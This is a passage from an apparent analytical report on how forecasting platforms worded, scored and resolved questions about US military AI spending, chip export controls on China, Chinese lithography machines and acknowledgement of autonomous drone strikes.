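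Under either rule, a small change in the figure can also change the score sharply if it crosses a band boundary. The early figure was only $2.8 million above a boundary. If it had been $3 million lower, the crowd's score would have jumped to 1.15 under the plain rule and 0.69 under the ordered one, although the difference wouldn't matter to anyone making policy. All these scores cover only the final forecast. Foretell's successors averaged scores over time, but the archive has no history of the crowd forecast for this question, so nobody can use it to calculate the crowd's average score.

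### Lost data and late data

An administrator voided the follow-up question with the note "Lost access to BGOV data", referring to Bloomberg Government, so Foretell never measured how well the crowd did on it. The archive contains no explanation for the lost access. Foretell had moved to the University of Maryland about three months before the data were due, and it may have lost a subscription in the move.

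A free source would have been safer, because outsiders without a subscription can't check the answer. INFER later advised forecasters who ran into a paywall to make their best judgment from what they could find. That is reasonable advice for making a forecast, but an administrator can't resolve a question that way.

The grant question used a different commercial source, the research database Dimensions. A Defense Department grant counted as an AI grant if its abstract mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it includes a biology project whose abstract mentions machine learning once and excludes a project whose abstract mentions only neural networks.

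In a follow-up question, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), the RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that the crowd's mean forecast was $94.6 million and the recorded total was $41.3 million, both for July to September 2020. But the original question, preserved as *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2020), covers July to December and lists the answer as $41 million. The web address that Page and colleagues cite for the original question contains a third period, June to December.

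If forecasters were predicting six months of grants and CSET counted three months, doubling the recorded total gives about $83 million, which accounts for most of the forecast error. If both figures covered the same period, the crowd overestimated spending by more than a factor of two, at least according to the data available at the time.

Those data were probably incomplete. In June 2020 Dimensions showed only $7.1 million in Defense Department AI grants for the first five months of the year, and Foretell left the first half of 2020 off its graph. The database's owners kept adding older grants, and an administrator eventually voided the follow-up because "back-filled data has undermined the integrity of the question." The same thing happened to a question about surveillance-related AI grants from the whole government, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S.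 government spend on surveillance-related AI grants* (2020). That question used the same two AI keywords and added "surveillance" and "facial recognition".

Back-filling is harder to deal with than a reporting delay. If contracts can take 90 days to appear, the organizers can wait that long, but no waiting period is certain to be long enough when a vendor may add old grants at any time. The additions also change the historical data that forecasters use, so people who answered in January may have seen a different trend from people who answered in June.

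The word "grant" also caused some confusion. In August 2021 a forecaster on a related question asked whether it included cooperative agreements, a similar form of funding. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications*, Foretell answered that it apparently did, because the Dimensions data did not distinguish between the two.

Because both questions were voided, CSET had Foretell's crowd forecasts for its two measures of defense investment in AI in late 2021 but no results to compare them with.

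### What the totals leave out

Even complete data from both sources would have covered only part of military spending on AI. The most obvious gap is classified contracts, which the public procurement database does not include. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Congress and the public often cannot even find out what types of AI systems the Pentagon is adopting. If the most advanced projects are also the most secret, the public total could stay flat while spending on the work that matters most for military power grows.

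Other AI spending is public but included in larger purchases. A drone contract may pay for the drone's steering software without mentioning AI. Such a contract would also fail Foretell's test if the government coded it as an aircraft purchase rather than research.

Officials can avoid this problem by counting the whole vehicle, but then the total includes a lot of hardware that isn't AI. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, its first dedicated budget line for them, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Aerial drones accounted for $9.4 billion of this, or 70 percent. The previous year's official AI request was $1.8 billion. Much of the apparent sevenfold increase must come from the wider definition, but the two totals alone don't show how much.

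Reorganizations can have a similar effect. The Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to oversee its adoption of AI (Forecast International, *Budget Trends and the Future of AI in U.S. Defense*, 2025). When such an office takes over existing programs, their funding can move under an AI heading without any new work. The defense budget is so large that relabeling a small share of it can outweigh real growth in AI spending. The request for fiscal 2027 is $1.5 trillion (Ma, *Trump is seeking the biggest defense budget surge in 75 years*, 2026), and 1 percent of that is more than the whole AI and autonomy request for 2026.

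Open-ended contracts are another difficulty. The government signs an agreement with a company, often with a high maximum value, and then places orders under it as needed. Fortune (2024) found that the Pentagon had one such agreement for Maven, its system for analyzing battlefield data, and that the only current order was $70 million to Palantir for a new user interface. The department had another 83 such agreements for generative AI. Federal records list them separately from ordinary contract awards. An analyst can count either the maximum value or the orders placed so far, and the two may differ greatly.

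### Current estimates

The Pentagon itself has struggled to produce a consistent figure for its AI spending. It requested $874 million for AI in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024 but gave no figure for the year between, according to Fox News. When Breaking Defense (2022) asked for the missing figure, the department's chief financial officer, Michael McCord, said his staff were "still arm wrestling the database". Two years later the department again requested $1.8 billion, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials could not immediately list all the programs the money would pay for.

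Research budgets across the government are no easier to follow. SCSP, a think tank that studies technology competition, blames a lack of standardized, timely and accurate reporting, and says late and irregular budgets in Congress make the problem worse (SCSP 2024). The official count comes from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research.

Analysts outside government usually estimate AI spending by searching for keywords. The market research company Deltek looks for AI-related programs in the defense budget in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* totals the money that all federal agencies committed to AI contracts. The most recent estimate, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), covers new federal contracts with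 "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. It reports both the money obligated, meaning legally committed, and the contracts' potential value if the government uses them in full.

| Measure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's official AI request (DefenseScoop) | Fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| AI-related programs in the Pentagon request, by keyword (Deltek) | Fiscal 2025 | $20.9 billion |
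| Requested AI research budgets, participating federal agencies (NITRD) | Fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI and autonomy (CDO Magazine) | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Contract money obligated, all agencies (Deltek) | Fiscal 2022-2024 | $5.6 billion |
| New contracts, money obligated, all agencies (Denford and colleagues) | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |
| New contracts, potential value, all agencies (Denford and colleagues) | September 2023 to March 2026 | $91.8 billion |

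For fiscal 2025, Deltek's keyword count is almost 12 times the Pentagon's figure. In the contracts that Denford and colleagues studied, the government had committed only about 8 percent of the potential value. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of that potential value, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about military spending.

Spending on AI seems to have risen, but by how much is less clear. Denford and colleagues report that obligated funds rose by 966 percent between their last two reports. The later report covers 30 months of contracts and the earlier one 20, but obligations per month still rose about sevenfold. Some of the increase may reflect a change in wording, because officials who once wrote "data analytics" in a contract description now have good reason to write "AI".

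A comparison with Foretell suggests that the older keyword counts missed a lot of AI spending. Denford and colleagues found $261 million in obligations across the whole government from October 2016 to January 2022. Under Bloomberg Government's categories, the Pentagon's AI research contracts totaled more than $400 million in the second half of 2020 alone. If early contracts often involved AI without naming it, a keyword count will exaggerate the growth since then.

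### Later spending questions

INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative do not seem to have asked again about total military spending on AI. Foretell's later questions used narrower measures, such as the value of Pentagon contracts with five big technology companies. CSET included this measure in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* With a list of companies, the organizers don't have to decide which contracts are about AI.

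Metaculus has a much longer-range question, *What will be the total US public spending on AI-related contracts* (2025), with a forecast of $78.2 billion for 2029. Only five people have contributed, so it hardly counts as a crowd forecast. How large an increase it implies depends on whether it refers to obligated money or potential contract value. The contracts that Denford and colleagues found average about $2.9 billion a year in obligated money and about $37 billion a year in potential value. The forecast is 27 times the first figure but only about twice the second.

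A forecasting question is much easier to resolve when one document settles the answer, as a question about general defense spending shows. In May 2025 the Metaculus user dylan.matthews (2025) asked how much that year's budget reconciliation bill would add to defense spending. Metaculus' *How much will the 2025 reconciliation bill increase spending on defense?* (2025) records a median of $274 billion from the first five forecasters. The community forecast later fell to $168 billion, and Metaculus resolved the question in July at $149.5 billion. That forecast was 12 percent too high, a smaller error than the gap between Foretell's two results for the same six months of AI contracts.

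## Questions about chip export controls and China's chip industry

The US government publishes additions to the Entity List in the Federal Register, its official daily journal, so a question about a listing should be easy to resolve by checking whether the entry appeared before the deadline. But a company can lose access to American technology without being added to the list, as happened in 2020 to SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading chipmaker.

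### SMIC and the Entity List

In early September 2020 a Defense Department representative said the Trump administration was considering adding the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the Entity List. American companies would then need a license to export to SMIC, which could hurt equipment makers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA the most. On 16 September Foretell asked whether the listing would happen by 14 October. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), 85 people made 172 forecasts, and the crowd's final forecast was an 18 percent chance. The government did not list SMIC by the deadline, so the answer was no.

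That was a good forecast by the usual measure, with a Brier score of 0.18² + 0.18² = 0.06, where a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.5. But the government did restrict sales to SMIC before the deadline. Later in September the Commerce Department told chip companies that it was applying its "military end-use or end-user controls" to SMIC, which cover exports that the Chinese military might use. On 18 December, nine weeks after the deadline, Commerce put SMIC on the Entity List.

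An official who saw only the question and its answer might have thought that SMIC had escaped restrictions. Foretell had asked about one legal instrument, and the government first used another. The deadline was also only four weeks away, although CSET had planned to ask about events 3 to 18 months away. With a deadline of 31 December, the answer would have been yes, and a forecast of 18 percent would have scored 1.34. Forecasters would presumably have given a higher probability with the later deadline.

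The September notice may even have helped the crowd, since a government that has just restricted a company has less reason to hurry to impose another restriction. The archive has no history of the crowd forecast for this question, so readers can't check whether the forecast fell after the notice.

### Counting both kinds of restriction

Foretell used a broader definition in its next question on the subject, which opened on 15 December, three days before SMIC's listing. Foretell asked how many of five other Chinese chipmakers would face new export controls in 2021. The five were the memory chipmakers CXMT and YMTC, along with Hua Hong Semiconductor, Hua Li Microelectronics and XMC. Foretell left out SMIC and the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua because the United States had already restricted both.

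The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China* (2020) counted a company if the Federal Register recorded its addition to the Entity List, or if popular media reported that Commerce had notified the industry that the military controls applied to the company. SMIC's September restriction would have counted under this rule. But including such notices meant using a less reliable source, because an administrator had to depend on journalists to find out about them.

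The final crowd forecast, from 88 people, was 64 percent for no companies, 21 percent for one and 15 percent for two or more. None of the five faced new controls of either kind in 2021, so the crowd's Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.67 for equal odds on the three answers. Forecasting closed on 1 April, nine months before the year ended, so the crowd couldn't improve its score by waiting until the answer was obvious.

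In October 2022, more than nine months after the period in the question had ended, the Commerce Department imposed much broader controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. These controls might not have counted toward the answer even with a later deadline. The question's background explained that the United States can restrict either technologies or companies, but only measures against particular companies counted, and the new rules largely restricted technologies, whoever the Chinese buyer was. Foretell's writers had broadened the question to cover the surprise of September 2020, but the next important policy took a different form.

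### Trade in chips and equipment

Other questions were about trade that the controls might affect: US exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, China's total imports of each, and the share of the leading equipment makers' revenue that came from China. Foretell intended these questions for a set of scenarios about the future of the chip industry.

Controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment can have opposite effects. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has more reason to make its own, but it needs foreign equipment to do so. In one of the scenarios preserved by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the United States and its allies expand controls on chips but limit those on equipment. China then increases its subsidies to chipmakers, including for purchases of foreign equipment. In another, China fails to build an independent industry and keeps buying foreign chips. Equipment makers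 lose some revenue but recover as chipmakers build more factories elsewhere.

The same change in a metric could support one of these scenarios and count against another, which was mostly not true of CSET's scenarios for 2025. Falling chip exports combined with rising equipment sales, for example, would fit the first scenario and count against the second. A single year's figures would still be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies that expect to lose access to foreign equipment may buy more of it while they can. Higher sales could therefore be a result of loose controls or of companies fearing that strict ones are coming.

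The revenue question covered the five largest equipment makers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Forecasters chose among five ranges for the share of the companies' combined 2021 revenue that would come from China. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) records the final crowd forecast:

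| Share of revenue from China in 2021 | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 4% |
| 20% to 25% | 14% |
| More than 25%, up to 30% (correct) | 44% |
| More than 30%, up to 35% | 29% |
| More than 35% | 8% |

The crowd gave the correct range the highest probability. Its plain Brier score was 0.43, compared with 0.80 for a forecast that gave every range equal probability. Its ordered score, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.09, compared with 0.20. Foretell used data from public company filings, whereas for AI contracts it had depended on a private subscription. The data did not match the calendar year exactly, and Foretell expected to have KLA's figures only through June 2021.

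The trade data needed to resolve a question on China's equipment imports in 2021 arrived too late to help anyone prepare for the broad American controls. Forecasting closed on 1 March 2021, after 59 people had made 71 forecasts. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), the question resolved on 21 December 2022, two months after the controls took effect.

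In 2022, INFER asked what share of ASML's lithography sales would go to the United States. It resolved this question much faster, less than four weeks after closing it, using the company's annual results. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of ASML's lithography sales will be to the United States* (2022) records 332 forecasts by 62 people, an average of more than five each. The revenue question drew only 84 forecasts from 63 people, so at least 42 of them never revised their first answer. The ASML question was open for nine months, which gave forecasters more reason to return.

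### The Metaculus tournament

Export controls are meant to affect what China can build over many years, so Metaculus, which allows very long deadlines, was better suited to questions about them. In December 2023 it opened a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI. Erich Grunewald, a researcher there, wrote the questions, and he and the independent researcher Chris Phenicie published an introduction to the subject for forecasters. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023) lists 27 questions, a final closing date in January 2033 and no prize money.

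The first-round questions covered both business figures and technical milestones. *Metaculus launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* mentions questions on how much of Nvidia's quarterly revenue in 2024 would come from China and whether any Chinese chip manufacturer would reach 20 percent of the world market. It also mentions one on whether a Chinese firm would, before 2033, market an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the most advanced kind of chipmaking tool.

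A second round opened in January 2024. *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament* lists its questions, which included whether China would produce a frontier AI model before 2027 and whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic AI chips, or for chips from the United States or its allies. These questions were closer to what IAPS wanted to know than questions about trade totals, since chips matter to AI policy mainly for the systems companies can train and run on them.

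The tournament has produced little public evidence about the accuracy of its forecasts. Nvidia's figures for 2024 have long been available, but neither Metaculus nor IAPS seems to have published an overall assessment. Two of the second-round questions are weeks from their deadlines, and the EUV question has about six years to run. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, at one point put the chance of a large order of domestic chips before 2027 at 95 percent. They were betting on a copy of the tournament question, so their figure is not a Metaculus forecast.

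### Experts and the crowd on lithography machines

In the fall of 2024, RAND put the same two questions on a similar subject to its crowd and to a panel of experts. Both questions concerned lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The immersion version uses a layer of water to focus the light further, and it can make quite advanced chips through repeated printing. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use light with a much shorter wavelength.

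Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, helped develop the questions. In an interview with the RAND Forecasting Initiative, she said the project began with the broad effects of US export controls and then narrowed to whether China could make its own lithography machines by a certain date. She planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts and use the results in policy proposals.

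The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, roughly half the speed of ASML's latest DUV model, to be produced before 1 January 2026. Its *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 1 January 2030. Both required the producer to be based in China and excluded machines used only for research, prototype development or demonstrations. News, industry reports and company announcements would determine the answers.

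RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*. Many details of the design are in *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* (2026), a critical article by the Chinese news site Guancha, posted on the NetEase (网易) portal.

The experts used the Delphi method, which RAND invented in the 1950s. Panelists forecast anonymously, learn what the others think and forecast again. This panel's six members included researchers on AI governance, China policy advisers and specialists in chip supply chains. They completed three rounds in one day. The crowd was 80 people on the RAND platform, about half of whom had been certified for high accuracy. They had more than five weeks to make and revise their forecasts.

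| | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 80 |
| Time | 3 rounds in one day | More than 5 weeks |
| DUV machine before 2026 | 25% | 37% |
| EUV machine before 2030 | 10% | 45% |

The experts thought there was too little time. According to Guancha, they reasoned that the lenses, moving stages, software and light-sensitive chemicals would all have to be ready together, and that even Canon had failed to challenge ASML. They granted that China already had ASML machines to study and that much of the basic DUV technology was no secret. Many in the crowd thought political will and money could make up for the lack of time, citing China's rapid progress in 5G, quantum computing and electric cars.

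Some details in the article don't match the published questions. Guancha describes both as assuming that US export controls would continue, but RAND's platform set no such condition. If only the experts received this condition, the two groups answered slightly different questions. The article also lists a news report from late 2025 among the crowd's reasons, but forecasting had closed a year earlier, so the report cannot have influenced the forecasts.

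### What "more accurate" meant

According to Guancha, RAND concluded that the experts were 12 percentage points more accurate than the crowd. That figure is just the difference between the crowd's forecast of 37 percent and the experts' 25 percent on the DUV question, the only one of the two whose deadline had passed. On the scale from 0 to 2, the experts' Brier score was 0.13 and the crowd's was 0.27. A forecast of 0 percent, made without any knowledge of chips, would have scored better than both.

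One result is very weak evidence about which group forecasts better. Suppose the crowd was exactly right and China really had a 37 percent chance. The answer would still have been no 63 percent of the time, and the experts would have looked more accurate every time simply because their forecast was lower. The method of comparing odds that Tetlock suggested for rival experts gives a similar result. The experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 75 percent and the crowd gave it 63 percent. A reader who began with no preference between the two forecasts should now be about 54 percent confident in the experts' one:

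0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.63) = 0.54.

The timing of the comparison also mattered. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows that the crowd forecast on the DUV question was 25 percent in early November, the same as the experts' final figure. It rose 12 points before the question closed at the end of the month. Guancha reports that people who forecast for the first time in the last week pushed it up. If RAND had used the crowd forecast from early November, it would have found no difference between the crowd and the experts on the only question with a known outcome.

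RAND did not score either question, because the policymakers it worked for were interested in a longer period than usual. That was a reasonable way to get long-range forecasts, but forecasters who joined in the last days knew that a careless answer would not hurt their records.

RAND may also have combined the two sets of forecasts differently. The platform generally used the mean, while Guancha refers to medians for the experts. In the first round on EUV, one of the six experts gave a probability of 75 percent. If the other five had all said 10 percent, the median would have been 10 and the mean 21. By the third round, all six were between 10 and 15 percent. Guancha could not tell whether good arguments or social pressure had made the forecasts converge, and noted that RAND had added an open discussion after the first round, which may have weakened the protection of anonymity.

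Guancha's doubts about the crowd are less convincing. Nearly two-thirds of the forecasters were under 36, only 34 percent came from the United States, and RAND did not know their professional backgrounds. They may well have lacked technical knowledge. But about half had earned their certification through accurate forecasts, so youth or nationality alone is a poor reason to dismiss them. Still, skill on questions about the next few months may not carry over to a technical project that takes decades.

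The EUV question should be more informative because the forecasts were further apart. If China fails to produce such a machine by 2030, the same calculation would raise a neutral reader's confidence in the experts' forecast to 62 percent. If China succeeds, confidence in the crowd's forecast would rise to 82 percent. RAND's platform has closed, so someone else will have to judge whether China succeeded.

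### A missed deadline

The answer to the DUV question was probably no, but events in 2026 made it look closer. In July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives planned output of around five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025 and that the Chinese machines depend on foreign parts, mostly Japanese.

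A few chipmakers had received prototypes in 2025, but RAND's rules excluded machines used only as prototypes. Production seems to have started about half a year after the deadline. As with SMIC, a slightly later deadline might have reversed the answer, but that depends on how many wafers the machines can process in a given time, which HotHardware lists as an open question. Foreign parts would not have disqualified the machines, because RAND required only that a Chinese organization produce them.

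Even the situation before the deadline was uncertain. Guancha reported that a machine from SMEE, a Shanghai lithography company, was being tested on SMIC's production line and that some sources put its speed near 200 wafers an hour. But *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 analysis by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, found that this machine existed mostly in statements and industry rumors. If such a machine had been working at a chipmaker in 2025, an administrator would have had to decide whether it was still a prototype, and RAND's rules included no test for that.

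### How much depends on the wording

The AI Futures Project considers the RAND and Metaculus forecasts useful but "sensitive to wording choices". Its example is a Metaculus question from March 2023 that asks when China will manufacture EUV equipment domestically. The answer is the date of the first "fully functional EUV lithography machine". The AI Futures Project argues that this could be a single prototype, finished many years before China has machines for mass production.

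Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically* (2023) had a median forecast of November 2027 in August 2025, with 27 forecasters and a middle range from September 2025 to October 2030. The estimate later moved to April 2028, with 28 forecasters. A reader who took these dates as forecasts of mass production could be wrong by a decade, even if the crowd was right about the question asked.

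The AI Futures Project made its own estimates from how long comparable work took elsewhere. For EUV, the global industry needed 23 years to get from the start of a commercial research consortium in 1997 to mass production of advanced 5-nanometer chips in 2020. The same 23 years would take China to 2038 if it began in 2015, or to 2044 if its serious effort began in 2021. A second method compares China's current prototype with ASML's early demonstration machines, which came 12 to 14 years before mass production of those chips, and gives 2037 to 2039.

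The same methods give 2032 to 2038 for large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips with Chinese immersion DUV machines. A handful of Chinese DUV machines in 2026 does not contradict this estimate, because RAND's question set a much lower threshold, based only on speed, with no minimum number of machines and no test of how precisely they print. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that advanced chipmaking requires both precision and high throughput. This supports RAND's decision to ask about wafers per hour but shows that the question omitted precision, which is also essential.

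| Source | What has to happen with a Chinese EUV machine | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | China makes a "fully functional" machine | April 2028 (median) |
| RAND crowd | A machine that can process 90 wafers an hour, other than a prototype | 45% before 2030 |
| RAND's expert panel | The same | 10% before 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production of 5-nanometer chips | 2037-2044 |

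The forecasts in the table don't all answer the same question, so different dates don't always mean disagreement. The RAND groups did disagree, because they answered nearly the same question, but the Metaculus date and the AI Futures Project's range could both be correct.

The AI Futures Project's dates have their own weakness because they rest almost entirely on the history of ASML. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked, can hire former ASML engineers and has strong state backing. AI could also speed up its research. But Chinese suppliers have less experience, and chipmakers have been reluctant to test inferior domestic machines. The project treats its dates as a starting point and recommends watching whether chipmakers such as SMIC put many domestic machines into regular production.

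### The machines China already has

Guancha's more basic objection to RAND's questions is that China's chip output over the next few years may depend less on building a substitute for foreign machines than on how many of them it can buy, repair and use more efficiently. China already owns hundreds of ASML's DUV machines and can use them to make 7-nanometer chips, perhaps even 5-nanometer ones. Citing research by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Guancha writes that the roughly 90 DUV machines bought in 2024 alone could support production of millions of 7-nanometer wafers.

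This is a fair criticism if RAND wanted to predict China's supply of AI chips. Dang's stated interest was China's route to independence from foreign suppliers, and the ability to build the machines does matter for that. But neither question could show what export controls had achieved. RAND could have addressed this by asking forecasters for two probabilities, one if the controls continued and one if the United States lifted them, and comparing the answers.

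The controls still leave China considerable access to chipmaking equipment. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block an EUV sale in 2019, and no EUV machine has entered China since controls began. But China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. Later restrictions stopped shipments of many advanced models and limited which factories could import them. In mid-2026, Dutch controls still allowed China to obtain one immersion model that can make 7-nanometer chips, the NXT:1980Di. Supporters of the MATCH Act in Congress wanted to block those sales.

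AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* blames a gap in the 2022 equipment controls. It recommends rules based on what a machine can do, a China-wide presumption that licenses will be refused, and limits on servicing machines already there. Servicing limits would affect existing production, which controls on new sales cannot do directly.

The older method of naming individual companies also has limits. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, concludes that strict restrictions have some effect on the companies they name, but that Chinese firms get around them by disguising the buyer. So officials could not have learned from even a perfect forecast of which companies would join the Entity List how much equipment those companies would lose.

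## Questions about autonomous weapons and military adoption

No public journal records how armed forces use their weapons the way the Federal Register records every addition to the Entity List. A platform that asks about autonomous weapons therefore has to decide whose account of an attack it will accept. It also has to define "autonomous". Foretell tried to do both in an August 2021 question about American drones.

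### The drone question

Foretell asked whether the US military would acknowledge, within a year, that it had used an autonomously operated drone to identify a human target and attack it with lethal force. The rules, which are still available in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021), set three conditions for a yes.

The news had to come from "a person or entity with authority to speak on the matter." A Pentagon press conference would clearly qualify, but a newspaper investigation presumably would not, however good its evidence. The rules did not list qualifying speakers, so an administrator would have had to judge harder cases, such as a statement by a senator who had attended a secret briefing.

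The drone also had to be an autonomous weapon as the International Committee of the Red Cross defines the term, which is a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting a target includes searching for, identifying and tracking it. If an operator picks out a person on a screen and software only steers the drone toward him, the drone has not selected the target.

Finally, the drone had to operate autonomously during the attack itself. Some drones can fly either autonomously or under manual control, and a strike under manual control would not count.

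These conditions would have been hard to meet in a single year. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited in Foretell's background text, the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, although its policy did not prohibit them. The military would have had to field such a weapon, or reveal a secret one, and then admit to using it on a person. The wording left unclear whether the attack itself had to fall within the year or only the acknowledgement.

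*Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) reports a crowd forecast of 17 percent on 4 November 2021, based on 184 forecasts. The experts CSET surveyed for the same study averaged 10 percent. Several forecasters argued that Russia or China might deploy the technology first and that the United States would respond in kind. Seventeen percent looks high for such a long chain of events in one year.

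### A period that keeps moving

The drone question used a format Foretell had introduced a week earlier. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) explains the need for it with an older question about whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September 2020. The date was arbitrary, because CSET wanted to know the general level of risk. A 10 percent forecast made on 1 July covered three months, while one made on 15 September covered only two weeks, so averaging them would mean very little. Foretell then tried asking about a fixed period in the future. This made the forecasts comparable but required a new question for each period, and by August 2021 the site was on the fourth version of the question.

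A rolling question covers a period of fixed length that always starts in the future. The South China Sea question covered six months, starting the month after the forecast. A forecast made in month 1 covers months 2 to 7, and if nothing happens, the site scores it as a no at the end of month 7. If a clash occurs in month 9, every forecast made in months 3 to 8 resolves as yes at once, because all of them cover month 9. Forecasts from months 1 and 2 resolve as no.

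The drone question covered a four-quarter period that moved forward each quarter. Forecasts made in August and September 2021 covered October 2021 through September 2022, and those made from 1 October covered calendar year 2022. Page describes the crowd forecast as the average of all forecasts, so the 17 percent figure may mix the two periods. Mixing them matters little if the risk was steady, which is also when the format works best.

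Rolling questions can also make a track record look longer than it is. A single acknowledgement in late 2022 would have resolved four quarters' worth of forecasts as yes, but those forecasts should count as roughly one test of accuracy.

The question closed on 29 January 2022, the month Foretell became part of INFER, and an administrator voided it, so the forecasts were never tested. The archive does not include a reason. Even the earliest period still had eight months to run, so no forecast could yet have resolved as no. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also preserves a scoring page for a second, suspended copy of the question, with a crowd forecast of 0 percent. That copy was probably an unused duplicate, so the figure is not good evidence that forecasters later changed their minds.

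The US military is not known to have acknowledged such an attack in 2022. If the answer was no, a forecast of 17 percent would have earned a good Brier score of 0.06, but an official could have learned very little from it about whether American drones had attacked anyone autonomously.

### Use, evidence, acknowledgement and importance

It is easy to confuse questions about whether an army used an autonomous weapon, whether evidence of its use came out, whether a government admitted it, and whether it affected the war. The answers can differ because an army can use such a weapon without leaving evidence, evidence can come out without an official statement, and an attack that a government admits may have no effect on the war.

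The chance of an attack can be much higher than the chance of an acknowledgement. Leaving aside older attacks, the chance of an acknowledgement is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the military would admit to it in time. If forecasters thought the military would admit to half of such attacks, their 17 percent forecast implied a 34 percent chance of an attack. If they thought it would admit to one in five, the implied chance was 85 percent. Nobody asked the forecasters what rate of admission they assumed, so their forecast is consistent with either figure.

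In one passage, Page shortened the question to the likelihood that "the United States uses a lethal autonomous drone against a human target," leaving out the acknowledgement requirement. The full wording suited his purpose better, because he was using the question as a metric for public distrust of the military, and people can only react to attacks they hear about. But the question excluded leaks, and a convincing leak might increase distrust as much as an official statement would.

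The best-known disputed case is from Libya, where the UN-recognized government pushed a rival general's forces back from Tripoli in 2020. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on the fighting and called one of the weapons involved, the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a lethal autonomous weapon. An article copied into the forum thread *Lethal Autonomous Weapons & Combat Drones Watch Thread* describes the Kargu-2 as a drone that loiters over an area and can use machine learning to classify objects and select targets.

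This description shows what the Kargu-2 could do, but not what it did. Foretell said in its background text that it was unclear whether the drone was under manual control at the time. Foretell's third condition was meant for this problem, and on the public evidence the Libyan case would fail it. A matching question about the Libyan government would also have required a statement from that government, because a UN panel has no authority to speak for it.

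The drone's military importance is just as uncertain. The government's forces won the battle for Tripoli, but they also had larger, remotely piloted Turkish drones and other Turkish help. Proof that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target would mark a milestone in the history of weapons but would hardly change accounts of the war.

Many attack drones in Ukraine have software that keeps them on course for the last stretch of the flight, after a pilot has chosen a target and jamming has cut the radio link. These drones don't count as autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition, because a person selected the target. The software may still matter a great deal militarily, since jamming is one of the main defenses against drones and both sides use enormous numbers of them. Some manufacturers have also said that their drones can find and attack targets alone and have done so on a small scale.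 Such drones would come closer to the definition, but the claims come from companies that sell the drones, and outsiders can rarely check what the software did in a particular attack.

A looser standard of proof solves only part of this problem. On the play-money market Manifold, *Will we see the first lethal strike* can be resolved using a report from a recognized international body or investigative reporting by at least two major news organizations, so no government has to admit to the strike. But its definition is much narrower than Foretell's, excluding standard computer vision, systems that recommend targets for a human to approve, and accidents. The Kargu-2 would probably not count even if it found and attacked targets entirely on its own, because classifying objects in images is standard computer vision. The two questions could therefore resolve differently even if nobody disputed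 the facts of an attack.

### What Metaculus asked

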